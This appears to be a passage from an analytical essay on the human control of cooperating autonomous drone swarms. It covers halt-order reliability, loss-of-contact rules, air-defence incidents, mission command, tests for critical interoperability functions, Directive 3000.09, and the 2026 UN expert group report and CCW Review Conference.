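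The halt order also has to reach every drone. If each of 20 drones has an independent 95% chance of receiving it in time, the chance that all of them do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At least one drone would continue the attack in the other 64% of cases, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the halt order as 95% reliable.

Sending the order twice would raise the chance of stopping all 20 drones to 95% if the second message failed independently of the first. But jamming that blocks one message will often block the next, and repeating the order takes time. Failures may also affect all the drones at once. If a single order reaches either all 20 or none, the whole group stops on 95% of missions and every drone continues on the other 5%. An average of 19 drones stop after a single order whether failures are independent or shared, so the average does not show this difference, as with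 the random choice between two sites.

Testers can measure all this directly by sending halt orders at random moments in trials with realistic jamming and counting the bombs that drones release afterwards. They should start timing when the reason to stop appears in front of the operator, because 8 of the 11 seconds pass before the operator presses the button.

### When drones lose contact

A halt order can't reach a drone that has lost contact, so somebody has to decide before launch what the drone will do then, and every option has drawbacks. Boulanin and colleagues mention fail-safes that make a weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it leaves its permitted area or malfunctions. A drone with a jammed radio may still be inside that area and working properly, so an assessor needs to ask separately what happens when contact is lost.

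| What the drone does | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the attack | Jamming doesn't protect the target | Nobody can call the attack off |
| Circles and waits | The operator may regain contact | The battery runs down, and the enemy can delay the attack by jamming |
| Returns | The bomb leaves the target area | An armed drone flies back over friendly troops and may lead the enemy to the operator |
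| Lands | Nothing explodes at once | Enemy soldiers or civilians may find the bomb |
| Destroys itself | The enemy can't capture it intact | The explosion may injure people below |

Drones in a group can also lose contact with each other. In the earlier example, six drones attacked a launcher, a radar and a truck, two drones per target, with the launcher as the highest priority. Suppose jamming cuts off drones 1, 3 and 5 from drones 2, 4 and 6. Each half treats the other three drones as lost and reassigns the drone attacking the truck to the launcher. Four drones now attack the launcher, although the operator planned for two. No drone has failed or broken a rule, but if the launcher stands near a clinic, the commander's estimate of civilian harm no longer holds. If the operator can reach only one half, a halt order stops only three drones.

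Permissions loaded before launch would prevent the extra strikes. If only drones 1 and 2 have permission to attack the launcher, drones that join them later can fly there but can't attack it.

Designers can also make the drones require permission to attack, which the operator's controls renew every second or so while the operator holds down a switch. If a message is lost, the drones may miss a strike, which is a safer mistake than continuing an attack because a halt order was lost. When the operator lets go, each drone's last permission expires without a further message. If a permission lasts two seconds, the 11 seconds in the example fall to at most 10, but short permissions also expire by accident more often.

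The enemy could disarm such a group by jamming its communications. An army that chooses a swarm because it needs little contact with its operator will therefore be tempted to let the drones continue when contact is lost. Research offers limited help here, and *A review of human swarm interaction* calls for more work on degraded communications. A defensible rule might depend on the target. For example, drones that lose contact could continue an attack on a ship in an exclusion zone but abandon one near a village.

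### What air defence crews could stop

Evidence about how people supervise fast weapons comes mainly from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examined 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated. In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires within preset limits, and the operator can at most veto an attack. Bode and Watts argue that handing more tasks to machines has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles".

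In January 2020, an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. Iranian officials blamed human error, and the case doesn't show that the system fired by itself. But the system can reportedly launch a missile eight seconds after identifying a target, which leaves little time for a veto. A supervisor who needed 11 seconds to stop the launch would be too late.

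People can make the wrong decision even when they have several minutes and correct information on their displays. In July 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after following it for several minutes. The ship's Aegis system showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending, and the officer who could have checked did not. Boulanin and colleagues treat this as a case of too little trust in a machine. Bode and Watts think that explanation is too simple, and point to the stress of the ship's first combat and the officers' unfamiliarity with a very complex system.

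The Patriot system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Boulanin and colleagues attribute them to people's inability, after watching a machine without taking part, to work out what is happening in an emergency quickly enough to react. The commander in charge of the Patriots described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who watches a swarm search for hours and then has ten seconds to stop it would be in much the same position.

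In 2014, a Buk missile launcher shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine, killing 298 people. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a separate radar, but this launcher was operating without them, much like a drone separated from its group. Bode and Watts report that the crew probably lacked the information needed to tell a civilian aircraft from a military one. It remains uncertain how much of the engagement was automatic.

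These cases are good evidence that giving someone the authority to stop an attack doesn't make that person able to stop it. They don't show how often supervision works, because Bode and Watts chose them after it had failed. Some of the failures also had little to do with automation. Bode and Watts say an operator needs a way to abort, but must also understand how the system selects targets, understand the situation and be able to question the system's choice. The crews in these cases supervised weapons that stayed within one commander's sight. An operator of 20 drones would have to meet the same conditions for weapons that are kilometres apart and may be exchanging targets.

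### Whether command can replace a last-second veto

If vetoes often come too late, it may be a mistake to look for human control in them. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual idea of control assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage every detail. As machines become more autonomous, they say, the human role moves from control to command. They draw on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the result to achieve and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve that result.

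This view has considerable merit. People regard artillery as under human control, even though a gunner can't call back a shell, because the commander chooses the target, the ammunition and the time. Careful planning may also protect civilians better than a veto that comes slightly too late, especially if the commander takes risks because they believe somebody can still stop the attack.

However, mission command relies on subordinates who understand what the commander wants. A soldier ordered to silence a trench can hold fire on finding stretcher-bearers in it, even if the order didn't mention them. Software that recognises only soldiers, vehicles and weapons will carry out the order. Hepworth and colleagues themselves judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A commander who wants drones to act on an intention has to turn it into instructions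 they can follow, such as the cap on total strikes, and will probably leave out something a soldier would have known.

Boulanin and colleagues seem to reject the reply altogether. They write that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace measures that let users make judgements about a specific attack. But a commander who looks at a particular trench this afternoon and orders an attack on it is making such a judgement. Their objection applies to designers and testers, who decided without knowing about the trench, and to the commander only once the situation has changed since the order.

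How soon civilians enter a target area depends on the place. Suppose the chance is 1% in any minute. The chance that somebody has entered is then 2% two minutes after the commander last looked, 26% after half an hour and 45% after an hour. Command without a veto may therefore be enough for a short attack on a small area that the commander has just seen. It is much harder to defend for an hour's search by 20 drones, unless the drones need new permission every few minutes and somebody looks at the area again before giving it.

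Before launch, a reviewer can ask the commander whether the attack would be acceptable if nobody could stop it. If the commander says yes, the reviewer should examine the plan, the limits and the age of the information behind them. If the commander is relying on being able to recall the drones, the reviewer needs evidence that the order will reach every armed drone in time.

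## Deciding whether interoperability functions are critical functions

Two drones can each pass every test and still drop two bombs next to a clinic because of a fault in how they cooperate. A legal reviewer therefore has to decide whether the cooperation software needs as much scrutiny as the software that selects targets. A treaty negotiator has to decide whether a weapon counts as autonomous if it cooperates on its own but a person picks every target. People who call interoperability functions "critical" may mean that the software needs that much scrutiny or that such a weapon counts as autonomous, and someone could reasonably accept one claim and reject the other.

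### Three possible answers

Weapons cooperate to perform other functions, such as searching, moving or attacking. One could therefore say that cooperation is never critical in itself, because any danger lies in the function it serves. Hayir mostly reasons this way about present weapons. This reasoning keeps the list of critical functions short, but it is only safe if reviewers examine how the whole group carries out targeting, because a reviewer who examines one drone at a time will miss the second bomb at the clinic.

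At the other extreme, one could call all cooperation between systems critical. A reviewer could apply this rule without tests, and a manufacturer would find it hard to evade. But it would also cover ten camera drones keeping formation and a convoy of cargo drones avoiding collisions. If all of these are critical, reviewers can no longer use the word to decide where to look first.

The remaining possibility is that cooperation is critical when it shapes an attack. This best fits Hayir's criterion, which concerns the meeting of weapon and target. However, Hayir gives no procedure for finding out whether a particular function shapes an attack.

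### Changing only the cooperation

The test proposed here is an attempt to supply that procedure. It is not Hayir's, and it has no legal standing. The tester runs a realistic mission twice in a simulator, changing only the rule by which the weapons cooperate. The sensors, the descriptions of permitted targets and the permission to fire stay the same. The function is critical if the weapons strike a different person or object in the second run, or strike at a different time or place or with a different amount of force.

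The new rule should be one the designers could reasonably have chosen, or one that a fault such as a lost message could produce. If the group makes random choices, testers have to compare many runs under each rule. One realistic mission in which the attack changes is enough to show that the function is critical. Missions in which the attack stays the same are weaker evidence. As with clean trials of the group, 300 of them would still be consistent with the attack changing in up to 1% of missions.

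**Formation keeping.** Five drones fly towards a trench side by side, 50 metres apart. A person has picked an aim point for each drone to home in on, as on the Maryland farm. If the drones fly in single file instead, with the same spacing, they hit the same five points. The only difference is that, at 20 metres per second, the last drone arrives ten seconds after the first, which could matter to an operator who wants to stop the attack.

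Now suppose that all five drones drop their bombs when the lead drone gives a signal. If they fly side by side, they hit a 200-metre stretch of the trench. If they fly in single file, only the leader is over the trench when it signals, and the other bombs fall 50, 100, 150 and 200 metres short. If a clinic stands 150 metres in front of the trench, the fourth drone's bomb hits it. A reviewer who treated formation flying as only a form of mobility would have called it harmless in both cases.

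Suppose three drones look at the same vehicle from different sides, and each one's software votes on whether it is a rocket launcher. Each drone mistakes a civilian lorry for a launcher 10% of the time and recognises a real launcher 90% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Votes needed to attack | Chance of attacking a civilian lorry | Chance of sparing a real launcher |
|---|---|---|
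| One of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

The cameras and the recognition software are the same in every row, so only the voting rule can explain the different results, and it is clearly critical. But if the drones run the same software and always make the same mistakes, the chance of attacking the lorry is 10% under every rule, and the reviewer should concentrate on the recognition software instead. A manufacturer who advertises voting as a safeguard should have to show that the drones' mistakes are independent.

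Even someone who thinks cooperation is never critical would probably want to examine this vote. According to the transcript of the United Nations' *2nd Meeting* (2025), the ICRC in March 2025 used "identify" to mean drawing up a general target profile or a list of potential targets, and "select" to mean matching a specific person or object against that profile or list. By that definition, the three drones are selecting a target together.

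Six drones carry identical charges, and a person has approved attacks on a launcher, a radar and a truck, in that order of priority. Each drone has an 80% chance of destroying its target. The software allocates the attacks by assigning drones to the launcher until the chance of destroying it reaches a set level, then doing the same for the radar and the truck in turn.

If the required chance of success is 95%, two drones go to each object, because two have a 96% chance of success. If it is 99%, three go to the launcher and three to the radar, which leaves none for the truck. The person approved the same targets in both cases, but raising the required chance exposes whatever is next to the launcher to 50% more explosive and spares the truck. If the person had instead ordered two drones to each object, changing the allocation would only have changed which of the identical drones went to which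 object.

These cases support the view that cooperation is critical when it shapes an attack. The same function was critical in some groups and not in others, though the groups differed only in when they dropped their bombs, how their mistakes were related or what the operator had fixed in advance. When a group's systems are armed, it makes sense to presume that cooperation shapes the attack until the manufacturer shows otherwise, since the manufacturer has the code and usually the simulator.

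### Objections to the test

The test counts messages as cooperation only if they belong to a joint decision, such as the claims at the clinic, where losing one leads to a second bomb. If one drone sends a truck's coordinates to a second drone, cutting the link stops the second drone from attacking, but this doesn't make the link critical, because the coordinates are a shared observation and the test keeps observations the same. The same radio can therefore be part of a critical function when it carries claims and an ordinary data link when it carries coordinates. A reviewer still has to check how a wrong observation spreads through the group, but as part of reviewing the sensors and the recognition software.

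A better objection, and a largely correct one, is that the test counts the same danger twice. Assigning drones to targets is a way of selecting targets, voting is a way of recognising them, and dropping bombs on a signal is a way of attacking, so a thorough examination of targeting would already have caught any danger in these functions. If testers have examined targeting with the whole group in the air, a separate entry for cooperation adds only paperwork. But each drone at the clinic had faultless targeting when it flew alone. Calling cooperation critical is one way to make sure that somebody tests the drones together, though a rule that reviewers must always test targeting on the complete group would work just as well.

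The test is also vague about how large a change must be to count. Moving a drone by a metre moves where its bomb lands, but nobody would call the formation critical for that reason. Reviewers can reduce the problem by setting tolerances before they run the test. If the bombs normally scatter over five metres, a shift of two metres doesn't matter. The natural limit for force is the amount the commander used to estimate civilian harm, and the natural limit for time is how long the commander's information about the area stays reliable. Two honest reviewers could still choose different tolerances. Hayir's criterion has the same weakness, but people can at least dispute a specific number when the tolerance is written down.

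Russia reportedly objected in 2018 that universal parameters for critical functions are unworkable. The test is partly consistent with this objection, because it contains no list of critical functions and gives different answers for different groups. Russia's more recent position goes further. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods. If every state applied the test in private, with its own tolerances, other states would have little to compare unless states shared at least their methods. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks, encouraged states to exchange their practices in legal reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for military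 and commercial secrets.

A function that is critical under the test need not be part of the definition of an autonomous weapon. If it were, the six drones would count as an autonomous weapon because they divide up the attack, even though a person approved all three targets. A treaty using that definition would cover many more weapons, and some states that might accept rules on target selection would probably reject it. The test is better suited to deciding what a reviewer must examine than what a treaty covers.

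### One weapon system or several

Before reviewing a weapon, a lawyer has to know what counts as part of it. Hayir uses a definition under which a weapon system is one or more weapons together with the equipment, services and people they need to be self-sufficient. This definition gives odd results for groups. At the Ukrainian trench, the bombers relied on the reconnaissance drone to map their route, so the three drones look like a single system. Six identical drones that could each search and attack alone look like six systems, even if they constantly reassign targets among themselves.

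Whether drones count as one system or several could determine how much force a legal limit allows. Under the December 2025 draft, states were to restrict the number of engagements that a system can undertake autonomously. With a limit of three, 20 drones would be allowed three engagements in total if they count as one system, but 60 if they count as 20 systems.

Whether the group counts as one weapon or several also affects the weapons review under Article 36. If the group is one weapon, adding a drone from another manufacturer modifies that weapon and may require a new review. If each drone is a separate weapon, a state could review every model correctly without ever reviewing the combination, and both drones at the clinic would pass their individual reviews.

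A practical solution is to review units together whenever the cooperation between them is critical. The five drones that drop their bombs on a signal would need a joint review. The five that each home in on their own aim point might need only a review of one drone and a check that they don't collide. This rule would apply in the same way whether a lawyer calls the group one system or five. But it would require a new joint review whenever the group gained a new type of drone or an update changed how the units cooperate.

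### Directive 3000.09

American policy defines autonomous weapons mainly by who selects the target. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* traces the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons to the 2012 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition, as quoted in Conn's *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016), includes weapons that operators supervise and can override. A group of weapons can therefore meet the definition even if an operator can order it to stop.

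The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023 but kept this definition almost word for word, and in 2026 Tan was still defending the Pentagon's definitions against an overhaul. The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may rank the selected targets and decide when to fire. Neither definition mentions cooperation between weapons.

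Under these definitions, the six drones are semi-autonomous as long as they can attack only the launcher, the radar and the truck that a person selected. Whether the software sends two or three charges to the launcher doesn't affect this classification. Unlike semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. An allocation rule could therefore determine how much explosive falls next to a clinic without those officials reviewing it. The directive's testing requirements would still apply.

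The directive's approach is sensible because armed forces have long used weapons that time their own shots or home in on a target somebody has picked, and senior officials can't examine all of them. But it works less well once several weapons share a list of targets, because selecting the list no longer determines what happens to each object on it.

### The UN expert group's report

On 4 September 2026, after three years of talks, the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems adopted a report by consensus. It contains "elements of an instrument", which are building blocks for a future agreement and are not yet binding. Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

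The words "operating together" cover cooperating weapons. Earlier drafts used "integrated combination" and then a "functionally integrated" combination. According to the United Nations transcript, Sierra Leone warned in March 2025 that readers might take "integrated" to mean a single physical unit and so leave out distributed systems. Israel wanted the text to focus on weapon systems and not treat supporting technology as a separate subject. By 31 August 2026, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), New Zealand was flexible about the exact phrase as long as the weapons and components worked together to identify, select and engage targets.

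The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one. The lawyer Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the two are not functionally integrated, though they might still operate together. In a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third unit may attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. Equipment that is not itself a weapon might then need an Article 36 review because it could contribute to an attack.

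This is a serious difficulty for reviewers, who can't review every possible network. SIPRI wrote that the characterisation in an earlier draft would not cover AI decision-support systems, which give people information for choosing targets. Under the adopted wording, a program that sometimes advises an officer and sometimes sends targets straight to a drone might count as part of a weapon while it is sending targets to the drone, or all the time if the capability to do so is enough.

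#### Targets that people have already chosen

Paragraph 25 also contains an exclusion that matters more for cooperation. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of this exclusion shortly before the adoption. The exclusion applies if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation. A system remains within the characterisation if people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to attack.

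Suppose a commander identifies a column of ten military lorries and sends six drones against it. The column is a particular formation, so these drones probably fall outside the characterisation, even though they decide among themselves which six lorries to destroy. If an ambulance joins the column before the drones arrive, their joint decision may determine whether a bomb hits it. In the trench example, whether the drones fall within the characterisation would depend on whether the operator chose that trench or only told them to attack any enemy position in the zone.

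Several delegations saw the problem. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target, not only the group. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the further it travels. It supported a Brazilian proposal to take account of the time and circumstances of the attack. Other delegations wanted the exclusion so that the definition wouldn't cover ordinary weapons. Israel had raised a fair concern in 2025 that a loosely worded definition could cover homing missiles that have existed for decades.

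The chair also recorded that the characterisation depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose. Six drones that can choose targets from a category might therefore fall within it even when a commander has picked the column. This is hard to reconcile with the exclusion, which depends on what people did before a particular attack. Sari expects the questions the characterisation leaves open to return in any negotiations.

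The report thus covers groups of cooperating weapons, but paragraph 25 does not treat cooperation as a separate function. The functions it names are identifying, selecting and engaging targets, which Nigeria's delegate described in August as the critical functions. Two groups with the same sensors and weapons would have the same status under paragraph 25 even if one attacked after a single vote in favour and the other only after a unanimous vote.

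#### Control and predictability

The chair summarised the rest of the report at the preparatory meeting in September. According to the United Nations transcript, the elements require "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with international law, and specify how people exercise them. The measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the "use and anticipated effects" of these weapons in different circumstances.

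That requirement concerns effects, so it is closer to predictability than to understanding how a decision was made. A group with a learned policy that nobody can explain might meet it, and Hayir's worry about decisions that people can't untangle would remain.

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS text shows how such elements could apply to cooperation. It would have prohibited using a system if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as the law requires in the circumstances. States would also have had to review modifications that significantly affect identification, selection and engagement, or the weapon's anticipated effects. An update to the voting rule would clearly need review. So would an update that put the five drones in single file, because it would change the effects of the attack even if the engineers called it a change in navigation.

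A reviewer should not assume that the adopted report contains these clauses. Austria complained in September that the final text had lost important paragraphs and that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. States also disagree about what the surviving text means. Turkey, whose companies make the Kargu and several of the other groups of attack drones, stated for the record just before the adoption that it understands paragraph 36D to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. It does not think that control has to be constant and direct in every phase. On that reading, software could redirect a drone from the truck to the launcher without further human approval, provided that a person had authorised attacks on both.

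Turkey also pointed out that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so the Article 36 duty of review does not bind it as a treaty rule. It accepts the report's paragraph on legal reviews only to the extent of its own obligations. Two neighbouring states can therefore join the same consensus report and still have quite different duties regarding the same group of drones.

### What the Review Conference decided

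The expert group recommended that the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorse the elements and decide on future work. Many states wanted that work to be treaty negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 states said in September 2025 that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the convention's 128 parties. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch thought that the adopted report did not reflect all the progress in the talks but was still a sufficient foundation.

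The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough to secure a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference, scheduled for 16–20 November 2026, ended on 21 November without one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The delegates instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only after it is drafted.

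The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both assessments are defensible. The mandate has moved from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, but a state that opposes a treaty can still prevent one in 2028.

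The law of armed conflict already applies to these weapons, which gives opponents of a treaty a strong starting point. If two drones bomb a target when the commander could justify only one bomb, the attack may already be unlawful. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm existing weapons do. Some may well do so. For example, a group that attacks only on a unanimous vote could spare more civilians than a tired crew would. The United States preferred voluntary norms, which states can revise more easily as the technology changes. Turkey did not want the expert group's work to become a step towards a binding instrument, or to restrict legitimate research and industry.

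Supporters reply that the present law was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. It prohibits excessive civilian harm, for example, but doesn't specify whether a limit on attacks applies to each drone or to the group. Austria warned that states would otherwise develop many different national approaches and interpretations. Such differences are a particular danger for cooperating weapons, since allies may fly their drones together, and munitions from different makers can assess the same vehicle differently, as in the CNAS scenario. Bangladesh argued that states accept limits on weapons when this serves their own security, and that if they waited, technology could overtake the agreement they had reached.

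It is unclear how many states support a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, Stop Killer Robots published an article headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but JURIST describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. A state that is willing to negotiate may still reject the result. A treaty would not bind the United States or Russia if they refused to join it, although it could influence which weapons their allies buy and how they use them.

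Negotiators can use the two years of drafting to address cooperation between weapons without reopening the definition. They could say that a limit on attacks applies to all the weapons that share out targets, and that a change in how weapons cooperate requires a new review if it alters the attack. Opponents of a treaty could accept both provisions in a non-binding framework. Meanwhile, reviewers will have to rely on Article 36, where it binds their state, and on national policies such as the Pentagon's.
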